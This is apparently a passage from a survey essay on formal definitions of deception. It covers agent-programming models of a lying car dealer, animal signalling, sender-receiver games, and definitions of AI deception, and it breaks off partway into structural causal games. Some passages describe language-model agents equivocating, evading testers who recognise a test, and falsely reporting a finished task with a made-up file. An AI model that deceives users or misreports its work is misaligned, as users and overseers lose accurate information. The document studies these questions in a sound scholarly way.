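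### The basic inference

All of this group's models build on a simple piece of reasoning that Sarkadi took from communication theory. Let p be "this car is safe" and q be "this car is worth buying".

1. The dealer wants the buyer to believe q.
2. He knows that p is false.
3. He knows that she accepts "if p, then q".
4. He tells her p.
5. She believes him, so she now believes p.
6. From p and "if p, then q", she concludes q.

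The dealer never has to mention q, because the buyer infers it in step 6 by correctly applying modus ponens. Information Manipulation Theory 2, the communication theory, uses the term *pars pro toto* (the part for the whole) for the dealer's selection of a fact that will convey the whole message, and *totum ex parte* (the whole from the part) for the buyer's reconstruction of that message.

This outline omits the premise that the dealer believes q is false. That premise is needed because an argument from a false claim can still reach a true conclusion. For example, the car might be unsafe but worth buying for its parts, in which case the dealer has deceived her about its safety but not about whether to buy it. The 2019 model fills this gap by including "q is false" among the dealer's beliefs.

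The same inference also works with a true premise, as in the case of the shining parquet. Sarkadi and colleagues note that in their own model, the deceptive answer is a lie only because they set up the example so that the deceiver believes p is false. If he believed p, he would deceive by telling the truth.

### A car dealer that can lie, bullshit or deceive

In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (2018), Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues implemented this reasoning as a working program. An agent-oriented language lets a programmer specify an agent by its beliefs, goals and plans for reaching those goals. Their agent is a car dealer whose goal is to sell a particular car, and it can choose between lying, bullshitting and deceiving.

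Suppose the buyer asks whether the car is safe, and the dealer says yes. He is lying if he believes it isn't, and bullshitting if he has no idea. He is deceiving her if he believes the car is a bad buy and says yes because he expects her to conclude that she should buy it. The same answer can be both a lie and a deception. A reader can tell which of these it was from the dealer's program, but not from the transcript alone.

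The 2018 dealer agent operates with complete certainty. It doesn't account for how much the buyer trusts it or whether its model of her is right, and it doesn't simulate her reasoning to find the best thing to say. It can't anticipate a customer like the carpenter, who rejects the claim.

Sarkadi and colleagues rebuilt the dealer the following year in a language called Jason, and their paper sets out how the program stores a theory of mind. The dealer's beliefs about the buyer are entries such as these:

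- believes(buyer, safe): the buyer believes that the car is safe.
- ¬believes(buyer, safe): the buyer does not believe that the car is safe.
- believes(buyer, inference(buy, safe)): the buyer would infer "I should buy it" from "it is safe".

The dealer knows that the buyer has no opinion about the car's safety if his list contains both ¬believes(buyer, safe) and ¬believes(buyer, ¬safe). If the list has no entry on the subject, he doesn't know whether she has an opinion. Jason also labels each belief with its source, so when the dealer tells the buyer that the car is safe and she believes him, her program records that the belief came from him.

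When asked a question, the dealer checks that she has no opinion on p and that adding p to her beliefs would lead her to infer q. If he is also confident enough of success, he answers p. If he isn't, he answers truthfully, which can mean admitting that he doesn't know.

The rule for answering p doesn't depend on whether the dealer believes p or q. If the car is safe and worth the money, he follows the same steps and gives honest advice. The procedure is therefore one for persuasion, and it becomes deception only when the dealer's beliefs contradict the conclusion he is leading the buyer to. This supports the believe-false condition, because the dealer's method alone can't show whether a sale is honest.

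### Stories under interrogation

In the storytelling model that Sarkadi, Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons published in 2019, the target is an interrogator who can argue back. This makes the interrogator harder to deceive than a buyer who asks one question and accepts or rejects the answer. Sarkadi summarises the model in the handbook that Castagna and colleagues edited. The deceiver's ulterior goal is to get the interrogator to accept the story that emerges from their dialogue.

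Both agents construct arguments in a form close to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's. In Toulmin's scheme, a fact supports a claim through a general rule, which may need its own backing. For example, "I was at home, because my car was in the drive" relies on the rule that I don't go out without my car. A neighbour who has never seen me walk anywhere could back up that rule. An opponent can attack such an argument, and the speaker can reply with further arguments. Together, the arguments form a narrative.

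Each agent's theory of mind contains more than in the car sale. It includes the attacks, backings and simple arguments that the opponent knows. A deceiver with an accurate model can therefore prefer a story that the interrogator cannot attack.

Federico Castagna's chapter in the handbook concerns a different kind of argument game, but an invented cross-examination in it shows the difficulty a deceiver faces without a model of the target's mind. A prosecutor asks a Mr Corleone about roughly 20 million dollars in his account. Corleone says he inherited the money from his Aunt Mary, who died a month ago. The prosecutor accepts this for the sake of argument, then produces documents showing that Mary Corleone died three years ago. Corleone says he meant another relative, Mary Rossi, and the prosecutor replies that no official record of a Mary Rossi seems to exist. If Corleone had known which records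 the prosecutor held, he could have chosen a benefactor whose death they confirmed.

In the storytelling model, success depends on the interrogator accepting the story, which isn't quite the same as believing it. If she runs out of objections, she may have to let the story stand while privately doubting it. Whether she has been deceived then depends on whether the definition is based on what she believes or on what she is prepared to act on. The storytelling model does let her expose the deceiver by argument, whereas in the uncertainty model she can only trust or distrust him.

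### Estimating the chance of success

Sarkadi and colleagues added uncertainty to the car sale by drawing on a second communication theory, Interpersonal Deception Theory, which is about the social constraints on deceivers and detectors. The dealer estimates his chance of success before he answers, using three numbers between 0 and 1:

- P(α), how far the buyer trusts what he tells her;
- P(β), his communicative skill, which in this model means how well he can read her trust;
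- P(γ), his confidence in his model of her beliefs.

He multiplies trust by skill, then multiplies the result by his confidence:

P(α, β) = P(α) · P(β)

P(θ) = P(α, β) · P(γ)

P(θ) is his estimate of success. The formula is pessimistic because it treats the three numbers as probabilities of independent events that must all happen. If the numbers are equal, each has to be about 0.91 for the estimate to reach 0.75. Low skill can only reduce the estimate, although a dealer who is bad at reading people might just as easily overestimate how much a buyer trusts him.

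Personality sets the thresholds for attempting deception and for believing an answer. A cautious deceiver attempts deception only if P(θ) is at least 0.75, and a reckless one only if it is at least 0.25. A sceptical target believes an answer only if her trust is at least 0.75, and a credulous one only if it is at least 0.25. A target whose trust is below her threshold believes the opposite of what she hears.

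The model also requires that the buyer know she lacks the information, which is why she asks, and that she not already believe the conclusion the dealer wants her to reach. The second requirement excludes the customer whose friend has already convinced her about the floor, a case that caused problems for several of the modal formulas. But it also excludes the case of the noisy neighbours, because the model covers acquiring a false belief but not being kept in one.

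Sarkadi and colleagues work through an example, applied here to the car sale, in which a cautious deceiver faces a sceptical target, with trust set at 0.4 and skill and confidence both at 0.8.

1. The buyer asks whether the car is safe. The dealer believes that it isn't and that it is a bad buy, but he wants her to think it worth buying.
2. He imagines answering "It is not safe". He assumes that she would believe him, and finds nothing in his model of her that leads from there to buying the car.
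3. He imagines answering "It is safe". He assumes that she would believe him and conclude that the car is worth buying, which is what he wants.
4. He estimates his chances. Trust times skill is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.256, or about 0.26.
5. This is below 0.75, so he gives up the lie and tells her that the car is not safe.
6. Her trust of 0.4 is below her own threshold of 0.75. She decides that he is lying and concludes that the car is safe.
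7. Since she thinks safe cars are worth buying, she also concludes that this one is worth buying.

The dealer told the truth, and the buyer formed the same two false beliefs that the lie would have given her if she had trusted him.

With a reckless dealer and trust at 0.8, the estimate rises to about 0.51. The dealer lies, and the buyer, although sceptical, believes him.

### Unintended deception

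Sarkadi and colleagues call the outcome of the first run unintended deception and consider it their most significant result. Changing only the two personalities, while keeping the numbers from that run (0.4, 0.8 and 0.8), shows how this deception arises.

| | Sceptical buyer | Credulous buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious dealer | He tells the truth; she believes the opposite and is wrong | He tells the truth; she believes him and is right |
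| Reckless dealer | He lies; she believes the opposite and is right | He lies; she believes him and is wrong |

The sceptical buyer is better off with the more dishonest dealer. Her distrust protects her from the reckless dealer's lie, but it leads her to a false belief when the cautious dealer answers honestly. The cautious dealer obtains his estimate by multiplying her trust by numbers no greater than 1, so the estimate can't exceed her trust. If her trust is below 0.75, he therefore always tells the truth, and she always believes the opposite.

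The effect can occur without scepticism. A credulous buyer also reverses what she hears if her trust falls below 0.25, and neither kind of dealer will lie to her at that level, so she too ends up with the false belief. Scepticism widens the range of trust in which this can occur, from below 0.25 to below 0.75.

Sarkadi and colleagues infer that sceptical agents can help deceivers reach their goals without the deceivers pursuing them or losing anything. The finding depends heavily on their decision to treat distrust as believing the opposite. If a distrustful buyer merely ignored the answer, as people often do, she would still not know whether the car was safe, and there would be no unintended deception. Many questions also have no single opposite answer. A buyer who asks what year the car was built and doesn't believe "2019" still doesn't know the year.

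The thresholds exaggerate the effect too. If trust is the probability that an answer is true, a sceptical buyer with trust at 0.7 believes the opposite of an answer she considers probably true. Her behaviour would make more sense if she reversed answers only when her trust was below 0.5, and the run with trust at 0.4 would still end the same way. So the result holds only for yes-or-no questions put to someone the target thinks is more likely to lie than not, and does not show that being sceptical is a mistake in general.

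It is also debatable whether this is deception. The dealer wanted the buyer to believe that the car was worth buying, but he gave up trying and told her the truth. The outcome therefore doesn't meet the group's definition of deception, which requires an intention, though it fits the wording of their separate definition of success. The case resembles the garbled message from the estate agent, except that the distortion happens in the listener's reasoning rather than in transmission. Representing such cases is still useful, according to Sarkadi's handbook chapter, because a model should help to settle whether an agent capable of deception is responsible for what happened.

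A cleverer dealer could produce the same result on purpose. As Sarkadi had pointed out in 2018, someone who knows that the target takes him for a liar can deceive her by telling the truth. The 2019 dealer can't plan this double bluff because, when he simulates the buyer, he assumes that she will believe whatever he says. He uses her level of trust only afterwards, to estimate his chances of success. To plan it, he would need a model of her model of him, which Sarkadi and colleagues left for later work.

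### The friend who drinks tea

These models rely on access to the deceiver's internal states, and Sarkadi argues that anyone studying deception needs such access. Suppose you hate tea but want a friend to think you like it, so you drink it in front of him every day. Your behaviour is his only evidence, and the best explanation is that you like tea. If he knew your intention, he would interpret the same behaviour quite differently. Sarkadi concludes that studying only inputs and outputs will most likely reveal nothing about hidden intentions or goals, and that a deceiver can generate misleading data for such a study.

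The example shows that a rational observer with plenty of data can be wrong, but the friend's data all come from situations in which you know he is watching. A behavioural account of deception can also use what you would do in other situations. If you order coffee whenever he is away, this suggests that you prefer coffee and that you drink tea for his benefit. It also distinguishes you from someone who dislikes tea but drinks it for his health, because that person would still drink tea when alone.

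Sarkadi could answer that if you want a friend to believe you prefer tea, and you are careful, you will drink tea everywhere in case someone reports back to him. This makes the deception harder to discover, but your behaviour could still reveal it. You would presumably switch to coffee if the friend moved abroad, or if you no longer cared what he thought. An observer may never see those situations. A tester has a better chance with a program, because they can often run it many times and change only who appears to be watching. This helps less if the program can recognise a test.

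The argument is therefore a good reason not to judge an agent by a narrow sample of its behaviour. It gives weaker support to the claim that a definition of deception has to mention inner states, because a definition can refer to what an agent would do in situations nobody has observed. Inspecting an agent's inner states is easier than studying its behaviour when a programmer has written its intentions down, as in Jason, but for a trained neural network, behaviour is likely to be a large part of the evidence.

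### Later work

The group has since moved from pairs of agents to societies. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* introduces an evolutionary deception game in which agents with different levels of theory of mind compete, and reports that deception drives the emergence of higher levels. Agents at higher levels can nest beliefs about beliefs more deeply, which the 2019 dealer could not do. Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, model how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in agent societies, keeping the three-way distinction from the car dealer example.

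Also in 2024, Sarkadi proposed DAMAS, a framework for modelling and explaining deception among people and machines. It borrows methods from intelligence analysts, who compare rival explanations of the same events. The proposal brings out a disagreement between the two theories combined in the 2019 model. According to Interpersonal Deception Theory, cognitive load, the mental effort of managing a conversation, is crucial to whether a deceiver succeeds. According to Information Manipulation Theory 2, lying imposes no more of it than telling the truth. The disagreement did not affect the 2019 model, which left cognitive load to future work. DAMAS also draws on truth-default theory, according to which people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. If that is right, unintended deception of humans is uncommon, because few targets are sceptical enough for it to happen.

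The 2019 model by Sarkadi and colleagues assumes values for trust, skill and confidence and offers no method for calculating them. Other researchers have begun to measure some of these quantities in language models. In *Playing Along (2026)*, a language-model defender holds private information and tries to steer the beliefs of an attacker who wants it. Another model judges whether the defender correctly predicted what the attacker believes and how far the attacker trusts the defender. The rate of correct predictions could provide an evidence-based value for P(γ), the deceiver's confidence in its model of the target.

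Milkowski (2026) applied Interpersonal Deception Theory to 1,100 games of Among Us, in which language-model agents try to identify the impostors among them. The agents deceived mostly by equivocating rather than by telling outright lies. Deception increased under social pressure but rarely improved the win rate. This fits the group's view that lying and deceiving are different, but evasive answers don't necessarily show that an agent has modelled its listeners. It might equivocate simply because its training discourages outright lies.

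Alon (2026), in *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, found that agents with excessive theory of mind became almost paranoid, reading too much into what others did. The sceptical buyer makes a similar mistake for a different reason, since she hardly models the dealer and simply reverses what he tells her. Alon also developed a framework that balances reasoning about other minds with principles from game theory and is intended to deter more capable agents from manipulating others.

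## Deception as a misleading signal that benefits the sender

The sales program that learned by trial and error to say "one careful owner" has no model of its buyers, so by the standard of Sarkadi and colleagues it doesn't deceive them. Biologists face the same problem with animals. A female *Photuris* firefly can copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that fly to her. This looks like deception, but a firefly probably doesn't intend to affect what other animals believe.

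Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, leave intention out of their definition. Intentions and beliefs are hard to measure in animals, and they matter little to a biologist who wants to know how natural selection shapes signals. A false alarm has the same costs and benefits whether or not the caller can form an intention and the listener a belief. On their definition, deception occurs when

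1. the target registers something, Y, from the deceiver;
2. the target responds in a way that benefits the deceiver and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is not the case.

For an alarm call, Y is the call and X is "a predator is near". Biologists infer this meaning because animals usually give the call when a predator is near, and others respond by fleeing. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) describes capuchin monkeys that give false alarm calls to steal food, nearly always from a more dominant monkey. The calls make nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40% of the time. Searcy and Nowicki's definition requires the target to respond, so only the calls that make the target flee count as deception.

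Searcy and Nowicki added the requirement that the sender benefit to an earlier definition that did not distinguish deception from a mistake. By benefit they mean fitness, so an action benefits an animal if it leaves more copies of the animal's genes in later generations. Requiring only a gain on a single occasion does not reliably exclude mistakes, because an estate agent who garbles a message by mistake could still profit from it. The benefit has to explain why the deceiver sends such signals, and a single lucky commission does not explain that.

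Searcy and Nowicki also don't count silence as deception. Suppose an animal calls when it finds more food than it can eat and stays quiet when it finds less. The call reliably means plenty of food, and the animal follows that convention when it stays quiet about a small find.

### The version for language agents

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) adapted this definition for AI systems that act only by producing text, because it avoids the difficult question of whether such systems have intentions. They changed only the first condition, so that what the target registers "may include the withholding of a signal". Searcy and Nowicki had left out withholding partly because rivals and prospective mates don't expect each other to cooperate. Kenton and colleagues include it because people expect an AI assistant to cooperate.

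This is meant to cover cases like the noisy neighbours, but it isn't obvious that it does. The customer has no idea that the estate agent is keeping anything back, so it is hard to say that she registers his silence.

The definition doesn't require harm to the target, so white lies count as deception. Kenton and colleagues intend this because they would rather know whether an AI's statements are true, even when a falsehood would be kind. The sales program also counts as deceptive if its training rewards sales and the car has had six owners.

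### Signals as changes in probability

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave this approach a mathematical form in his 2010 book *Signals*. He used sender-receiver games, which David Lewis had introduced in 1969. The sender is the possible deceiver and the receiver is the target. A round goes like this:

1. Chance picks a state of the world.
2. The deceiver observes the state and sends a signal.
3. The target observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act.
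4. Each player gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act.

The signals mean nothing at the start. A signal carries information once the deceiver sends it more often in some states than in others, because it then changes the probabilities of the states. Skyrms wanted a theory that would cover bacteria, so these probabilities don't have to be anyone's opinions. (Researchers have since had language models play such games.)

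Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits from it "at the expense of the receiver". He measures both the benefit and the expense against what each player would have got if the receiver had known the true state.

Take the fireflies. Suppose that before any flash, the probability that a patch of grass holds a mate is 0.09, that it holds a predator is 0.01, and that it holds neither is 0.90. Mates and predators both always flash, and nothing else does. A flash therefore rules out "neither" and leaves mates and predators in the same ratio as before, nine to one:

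P(mate | flash) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9

P(predator | flash) = 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.1

A male firefly that approaches every flash finds a mate nine times in ten, so approaching benefits him on average unless the loss from death is greater than the gain from nine matings.

A predator's flash raises the probability of a false state, "mate", from 0.09 to 0.9, which makes the flash misinformation. Skyrms also calls it deception, because the predator gets a meal that she would have missed if the male had known the truth, and he dies. But the flash also raises the probability of the true state, "predator", from 0.01 to 0.1.

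### Accuracy as the test of misleading

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that benefits the deceiver, but they think his test for whether a signal is misleading is wrong. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you lift the third, which is empty. Your probabilities for the cups go from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. You have learned something, but Skyrms's test counts this as misinformation because you now assign a higher probability to the other empty cup.

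His test also gives strange results over several steps. Suppose the first of three states is true and the target starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. One piece of evidence changes her probabilities to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. By his test, this evidence is misleading because the probability of the second state, which is false, has risen. Evidence that then returned her to her starting point would also be misleading, because the probability of the third state, also false, would rise. The same is true of evidence that instead moved her on to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though all three probabilities would then be closer to the truth than when she started.

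Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the target's probabilities less accurate overall. Their baseline is what the probabilities were before the signal, whereas the economist Joel Sobel's definition looks at what other messages would have produced. Philosophers have not settled how to measure accuracy, and two of the candidates are these:

- The logarithmic rule looks only at the probability of the true state. The inaccuracy is −ln of that probability.
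- The Brier rule takes the gap between each probability and its ideal value, which is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. It squares the gaps and adds them up.

The table applies both rules to a predator's flash. Lower scores are better.

| | Before the flash | After the flash |
|---|---|---|
| Mate | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Predator (true) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0 |
| Logarithmic inaccuracy | 4.61 | 2.30 |
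| Brier inaccuracy | 1.80 | 1.62 |

By both rules, the flash moves the male closer to the truth. Fallis and Lewis accept the odd consequence that it is neither misleading nor deceptive. They call it sneaky, like failing to reveal the whole truth. They add that the flash did mislead when the mimicry first began, because it made a mate look certain and so lowered the probability of a predator from 0.01 to 0. On this account, the predators stopped deceiving the males once the males' responses had adjusted to them, even though the predators still ate the males. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a blog essay on the same example, compares this to an executive who asked whether a lie is still a lie if everyone knows about it.

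The verdict on fireflies can depend on the scoring rule, although Fallis and Lewis stay neutral between the rules because they think the choice doesn't affect their argument. If mates are more common, the starting probabilities might be 0.30 for a mate, 0.01 for a predator and 0.69 for neither. A flash then raises the probability of a mate to about 0.97 and of a predator to about 0.03. When a predator sends the flash, the logarithmic score still improves, from 4.61 to 3.43, but the Brier score gets worse, from 1.55 to 1.87, because the male is now nearly certain of something false. Fallis and Lewis could count this against the Brier rule. An earlier paper of theirs is titled *The Brier Rule Is Not a Good Measure of Epistemic Utility*.

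A reader's comment on the blog essay describes a case where the logarithmic rule seems worse than the Brier score. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and one third point the opposite way to hinder her. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". Her probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so by the logarithmic rule she is better informed. But her probability for south rises to 2/3, and she walks directly away from the object. Her Brier score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89, which fits the natural judgement that the witness misled her.

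The result also depends on how one divides the possibilities. With the original numbers, if the only question is whether the patch holds a mate, the flash lowers the probability of "no mate" from 0.91 to 0.1. When a predator flashed, "no mate" is true, so the male ends up further from the truth by any reasonable measure. The flash informs him about predators but misleads him about mates, and a single score for all three states combines the two effects.

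The definition would be clearer if it specified what a signal misleads the target about, as the logical definitions do with their proposition φ. But it would then need a way to pick out the claim that matters, which is the same problem as in the cups example. If the ball is under the second cup, lifting the empty third cup misleads you about whether the ball is under the first.

### The meaning of a signal

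One candidate is the claim that the signal expresses. Skyrms and Barrett propose reading a signal's meaning from the situations in which the two players have a common interest. When a *Photinus* female flashes to a *Photinus* male, both gain if he comes, and in those situations the flash goes with a female ready to mate. The flash therefore means that a female is ready to mate, and it is false when a predator sends it. Similarly, false cries of "wolf" don't determine what the word means, and wouldn't even if most cries were false.

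Skyrms and Barrett admit that the proposal does not settle what a signal means when the players never have a common interest. Jonathan Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) instead takes the meaning from the nearest separating equilibrium, the closest stable pattern in which each state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett object that this equilibrium can assign a signal to a state in which nobody ever sends it.

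Fallis and Lewis (2021) later gave their own account of content in *Animal deception and the content of signals*. On this account, the mimic does mislead and deceive the male, so they no longer have to accept the odd verdict on the predator's flash.

These accounts probably suit language agents better than fireflies. "I have sent the label" gets its meaning from the many people who use those words honestly, and an agent that repeatedly says it falsely doesn't change that meaning. But these accounts don't explain how someone can deceive with a true statement, such as the estate agent's remark that the parquet shines.

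Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, avoid this by putting the falsehood in the target's mind. They call something deceptive if its function is to give the target a false representation by partly copying something else. A stick insect copies a branch, and a liar's sentence copies what an honest speaker would say. The function can come from natural selection or from a person's intentions, so the definition covers both cases. It doesn't require a signal, a benefit or success, so the lie to the carpenter also counts. Applying it requires knowing what the act is for and what the target represents, which a sender-receiver game doesn't specify.

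### Choosing the baseline for benefit

Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures benefit. When a definition doesn't require intention, benefit is what separates deception from accident, and it can do so only if it helps explain why the deceiver keeps sending the signal. Skyrms compares the deceiver's payoff with what she would get if the target knew the truth. But telling the whole truth may not be one of her options, and another action may give her a higher payoff than either deceiving the target or telling the truth.

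In one signaling game, a misleading signal earns the sender a payoff of 4. She would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so the signal benefits her by Skyrms's standard. But she also has an uninformative signal that earns her 12, and she averages 4.5 across the three signals she uses. Because the misleading signal earns less than her average, natural selection would make it rarer, and she may be sending it only by accident.

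The opposite error, missing a case of deception, occurs in another game. Females come in three types (terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic) but have only two signals. Terrestrial females use one signal, and the other two types share the other. The male responds to the shared signal by going where aquatic females do best. An amphibious female gets a payoff of 2 there, but 5 if she sends the terrestrial signal. She would get 10 if the male knew her type, so by Skyrms's baseline she doesn't benefit from the lie. Fallis and Lewis count it as deception because selection favours the lie over the signal she would otherwise send.

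I think they are right about the baseline, because an agent learns from the results of the things it could have said, and often none of those would have given the target full knowledge.

They also drop the requirement that the target lose something. That requirement would exclude lies told for the target's own good, and the target's loss doesn't explain why the deceiver sends the signal. Skyrms himself didn't think the requirement mattered much.

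### Deception within a fair arrangement

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects that two players can cooperate perfectly and still send signals that count as deceptive. His example is a game that Skyrms used to illustrate deception and that Fallis and Lewis turn into a story about mating. There are three equally common types of female. The male chooses where to mate but can't see the female's type. Each cell lists the female's payoff first and the male's second.

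| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females both want the beach and can get it by sending the same signal. The male can't tell them apart, so he chooses the beach, which guarantees him a payoff of 8. Skyrms calls this deception. Fallis and Lewis don't, because the signal only rules out aquatic females, as in the empty cup example. Skyrms used a variant of the game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible, but if Fallis and Lewis are right, no signal in his example deceives anyone.

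Their own example of deception in this game is not entirely convincing either, because the female gains nothing from misleading the male. Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females each signal their true type seven times in nine and the other type twice in nine. When an amphibious female signals "terrestrial", the probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9, so she misleads the male. She gets 10, and neither player could do better by changing strategy. But the male goes to the beach whichever signal he receives, so she would also have got 10 by telling the truth.

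Martínez looks for a fair compromise in the same game. He treats the two strategies together as one communication channel that determines where each type of female mates, and he scores the channel separately for each player. Among the channels where neither player can gain unless the other loses, the female's average payoff ranges from 4.7 to 10 and the male's from 8.7 to 10. In the channel halfway between these extremes, she averages 7.3 and he 9.3. In this channel, terrestrial females mate on land 30% of the time and on the beach 70%, amphibious females mate in the water 70% of the time and on the beach 30%, and aquatic females always mate in the water.

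The players can use this channel with one signal for each place, and the male follows the signal. The beach signal then comes from terrestrial females 70% of the time and from amphibious females 30%. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability of her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and the probability that she is terrestrial rises to 0.70. Her payoff is 10 instead of 2. Her signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and Martínez notes that it is also misleading under the logarithmic and Brier scoring rules.

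He doesn't conclude that Skyrms's definition is wrong. His complaint is about calling such a signal manipulative when the whole arrangement treats both players equally. This seems right, but it doesn't make the signal honest. The same channel can run without misleading anyone. The female always reveals her type, and the male agrees to go to the beach with 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious ones. Everyone mates in the same places as often as before and gets the same payoffs. The fairness belongs to the channel, while the deception belongs to one way of running it. (Both versions need something to hold them in place. In the first, the female would do better by asking for the beach more often, and in the second, the male would do better by going back on the deal.)

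A signal can be deceptive without being exploitative, which is another reason to leave the target's loss out of the definition. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, another blog essay, describes a hypothetical health agency that is short of masks and advises the public against getting them so that doctors will have enough. The advice might lead to the best use of the masks, but it would leave anyone who took it as information about avoiding disease worse informed. One reader replied that such signals are exceptions among mostly honest ones. People usually benefit from relying on the agency's statements, but in this case they do not.

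### Benefit for a trained model

The formal definition in *AI Deception*, the 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues, comes from the same biological tradition. At time t, the deceiver sends a signal Yₜ, and the target forms a belief Xₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The signal is deceptive if Xₜ differs from the deceiver's own belief, Aₜ is a rational response to Xₜ given the target's limits, and Aₜ benefits or could benefit the deceiver. The benefit may be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect.

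A deceiver can shape the target's beliefs over many messages. The survey calls this sustained deception if those beliefs persistently diverge from the truth in a way that increases, or could increase, the deceiver's utility.

The two parts of the definition use different standards. To be deceptive, a single signal has to produce a belief that differs from the deceiver's, while a series has to produce beliefs that differ from the facts. Suppose the estate agent who wrongly believes in the renovation mentions it every day for a month. None of his messages is deceptive, but together they fit the description of sustained deception. Because a single signal is compared with the deceiver's own belief, a tester also has to know what the model believes. The definition doesn't require intention, but unlike Searcy and Nowicki's, it still depends on a mental state.

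The benefit clause excludes very little by itself. Almost any falsehood that pleases a user could lead to more use of the model, which the survey counts as a benefit. The survey's further tests exclude accidents, for example by checking whether a falsehood recurs and becomes more likely as the benefit grows. These tests could miss a well-established habit, because a model that has learned to report success every time will do so however large the benefit, and the tester will find no correlation between the benefit and how often the model reports success.

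It is also unclear what benefits a model. Kenton and colleagues suggest two answers. Under the first, a response benefits the model if it lowers the loss or raises the reward used in training. Developers choose this training objective and can measure it, whereas biologists can't do the same with fitness. This answer also suggests a remedy, which is to stop rewarding the falsehood. Under the second, a response benefits the model if it serves the objective the model seems to pursue outside its training conditions, which may differ from the training objective. This would cover a model with its own goals, but testers have to infer those goals from its behaviour, and functional definitions were supposed to avoid a similar problem.

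If benefit is measured by the training objective, whether a model's falsehoods can count as deception depends on how it was trained. A model trained only to predict text is scored on how well it predicts the next word. Readers' responses don't affect that score, so the model can't benefit from them, and all its falsehoods are errors under this definition. If the model is then trained to earn high ratings from people, it can benefit when a rater believes a false answer. If the model stops learning after release, users' responses no longer change it, and "benefit" can only mean that similar responses earned reward in the past.

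The agent that sent a made-up file in place of the return label may therefore have deceived its user or made an error, depending on how its developers trained it. If they rewarded reports of finished tasks without checking the tasks, false reports like this one had brought the agent reward. If they didn't, the report may have been an error, although it misled the user just as much. A tester outside the company usually can't determine whether it was deception or error.

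## Deception in causal models of games

If deception must benefit the agent, whether a false report counts as deception can depend on how the developers trained it. Francis Rhys Ward and his colleagues instead return to Carson's definition, which requires belief and intention, and infer both from how the agent would have behaved in other circumstances. They judge its beliefs by what it would have done if it had known the truth, and its intentions by what it would have done if the outcome it wanted had been guaranteed.

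To answer such questions, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use a kind of model that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, built by combining game theory with causal graphs. A structural causal game is a diagram with three types of variable:

- chance variables, which no agent controls;
- decisions, each of which belongs to an agent;
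- utilities, which are the agents' payoffs.

Arrows show which variables affect which, and what each agent observes before it decides. A decision has no probabilities until its agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do given what it observes. Together, all the agents' policies and the random outcomes determine everything that happens in a round.

A researcher can use such a model to predict how often one agent will attack another, or what would happen if an outsider forced an agent to retreat. The researcher can also ask counterfactual questions about a particular round, such as whether a target that didn't attack would have attacked if it had known the truth. The definitions below depend on such questions.

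### The war game

Ward and colleagues' main example is a war game adapted from earlier work on signalling. The deceiver is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the deceiver knows which. It either defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack.

The deceiver gets 2 if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 for defending when it is strong or retreating when it is weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak deceiver or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

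Suppose the target attacks only when the deceiver retreats. The table compares an honest policy for the deceiver, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak, with a policy of always defending.

| Deceiver's policy | Its payoff when strong | Its payoff when weak | Its average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 0.9 |

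The deceiver does better by always defending. The target then learns nothing from what it sees, which is called pooling, and its best guess is still that the deceiver is strong. Sparing the deceiver earns the target 0.9 on average, while attacking would earn it 0.1. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. In one round out of ten, the target spares a weak deceiver.

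### Belief, intention and deception

Ward and colleagues define three terms.

- **Belief.** An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knows φ is true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends to influence something if doing so was its reason for its decision. If it could have had the effect anyway, it would have decided differently.
- **Deception.** The deceiver deceives the target about φ if (1) the deceiver intends to bring about the target's decision, (2) the target believes φ, and φ is false, and (3) the deceiver does not believe φ.

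Let φ be "the deceiver is strong", and take a round in which the deceiver is weak. The target doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it knew the deceiver was strong. It would have attacked if it had known the deceiver was weak. The target therefore believes φ, which is false.

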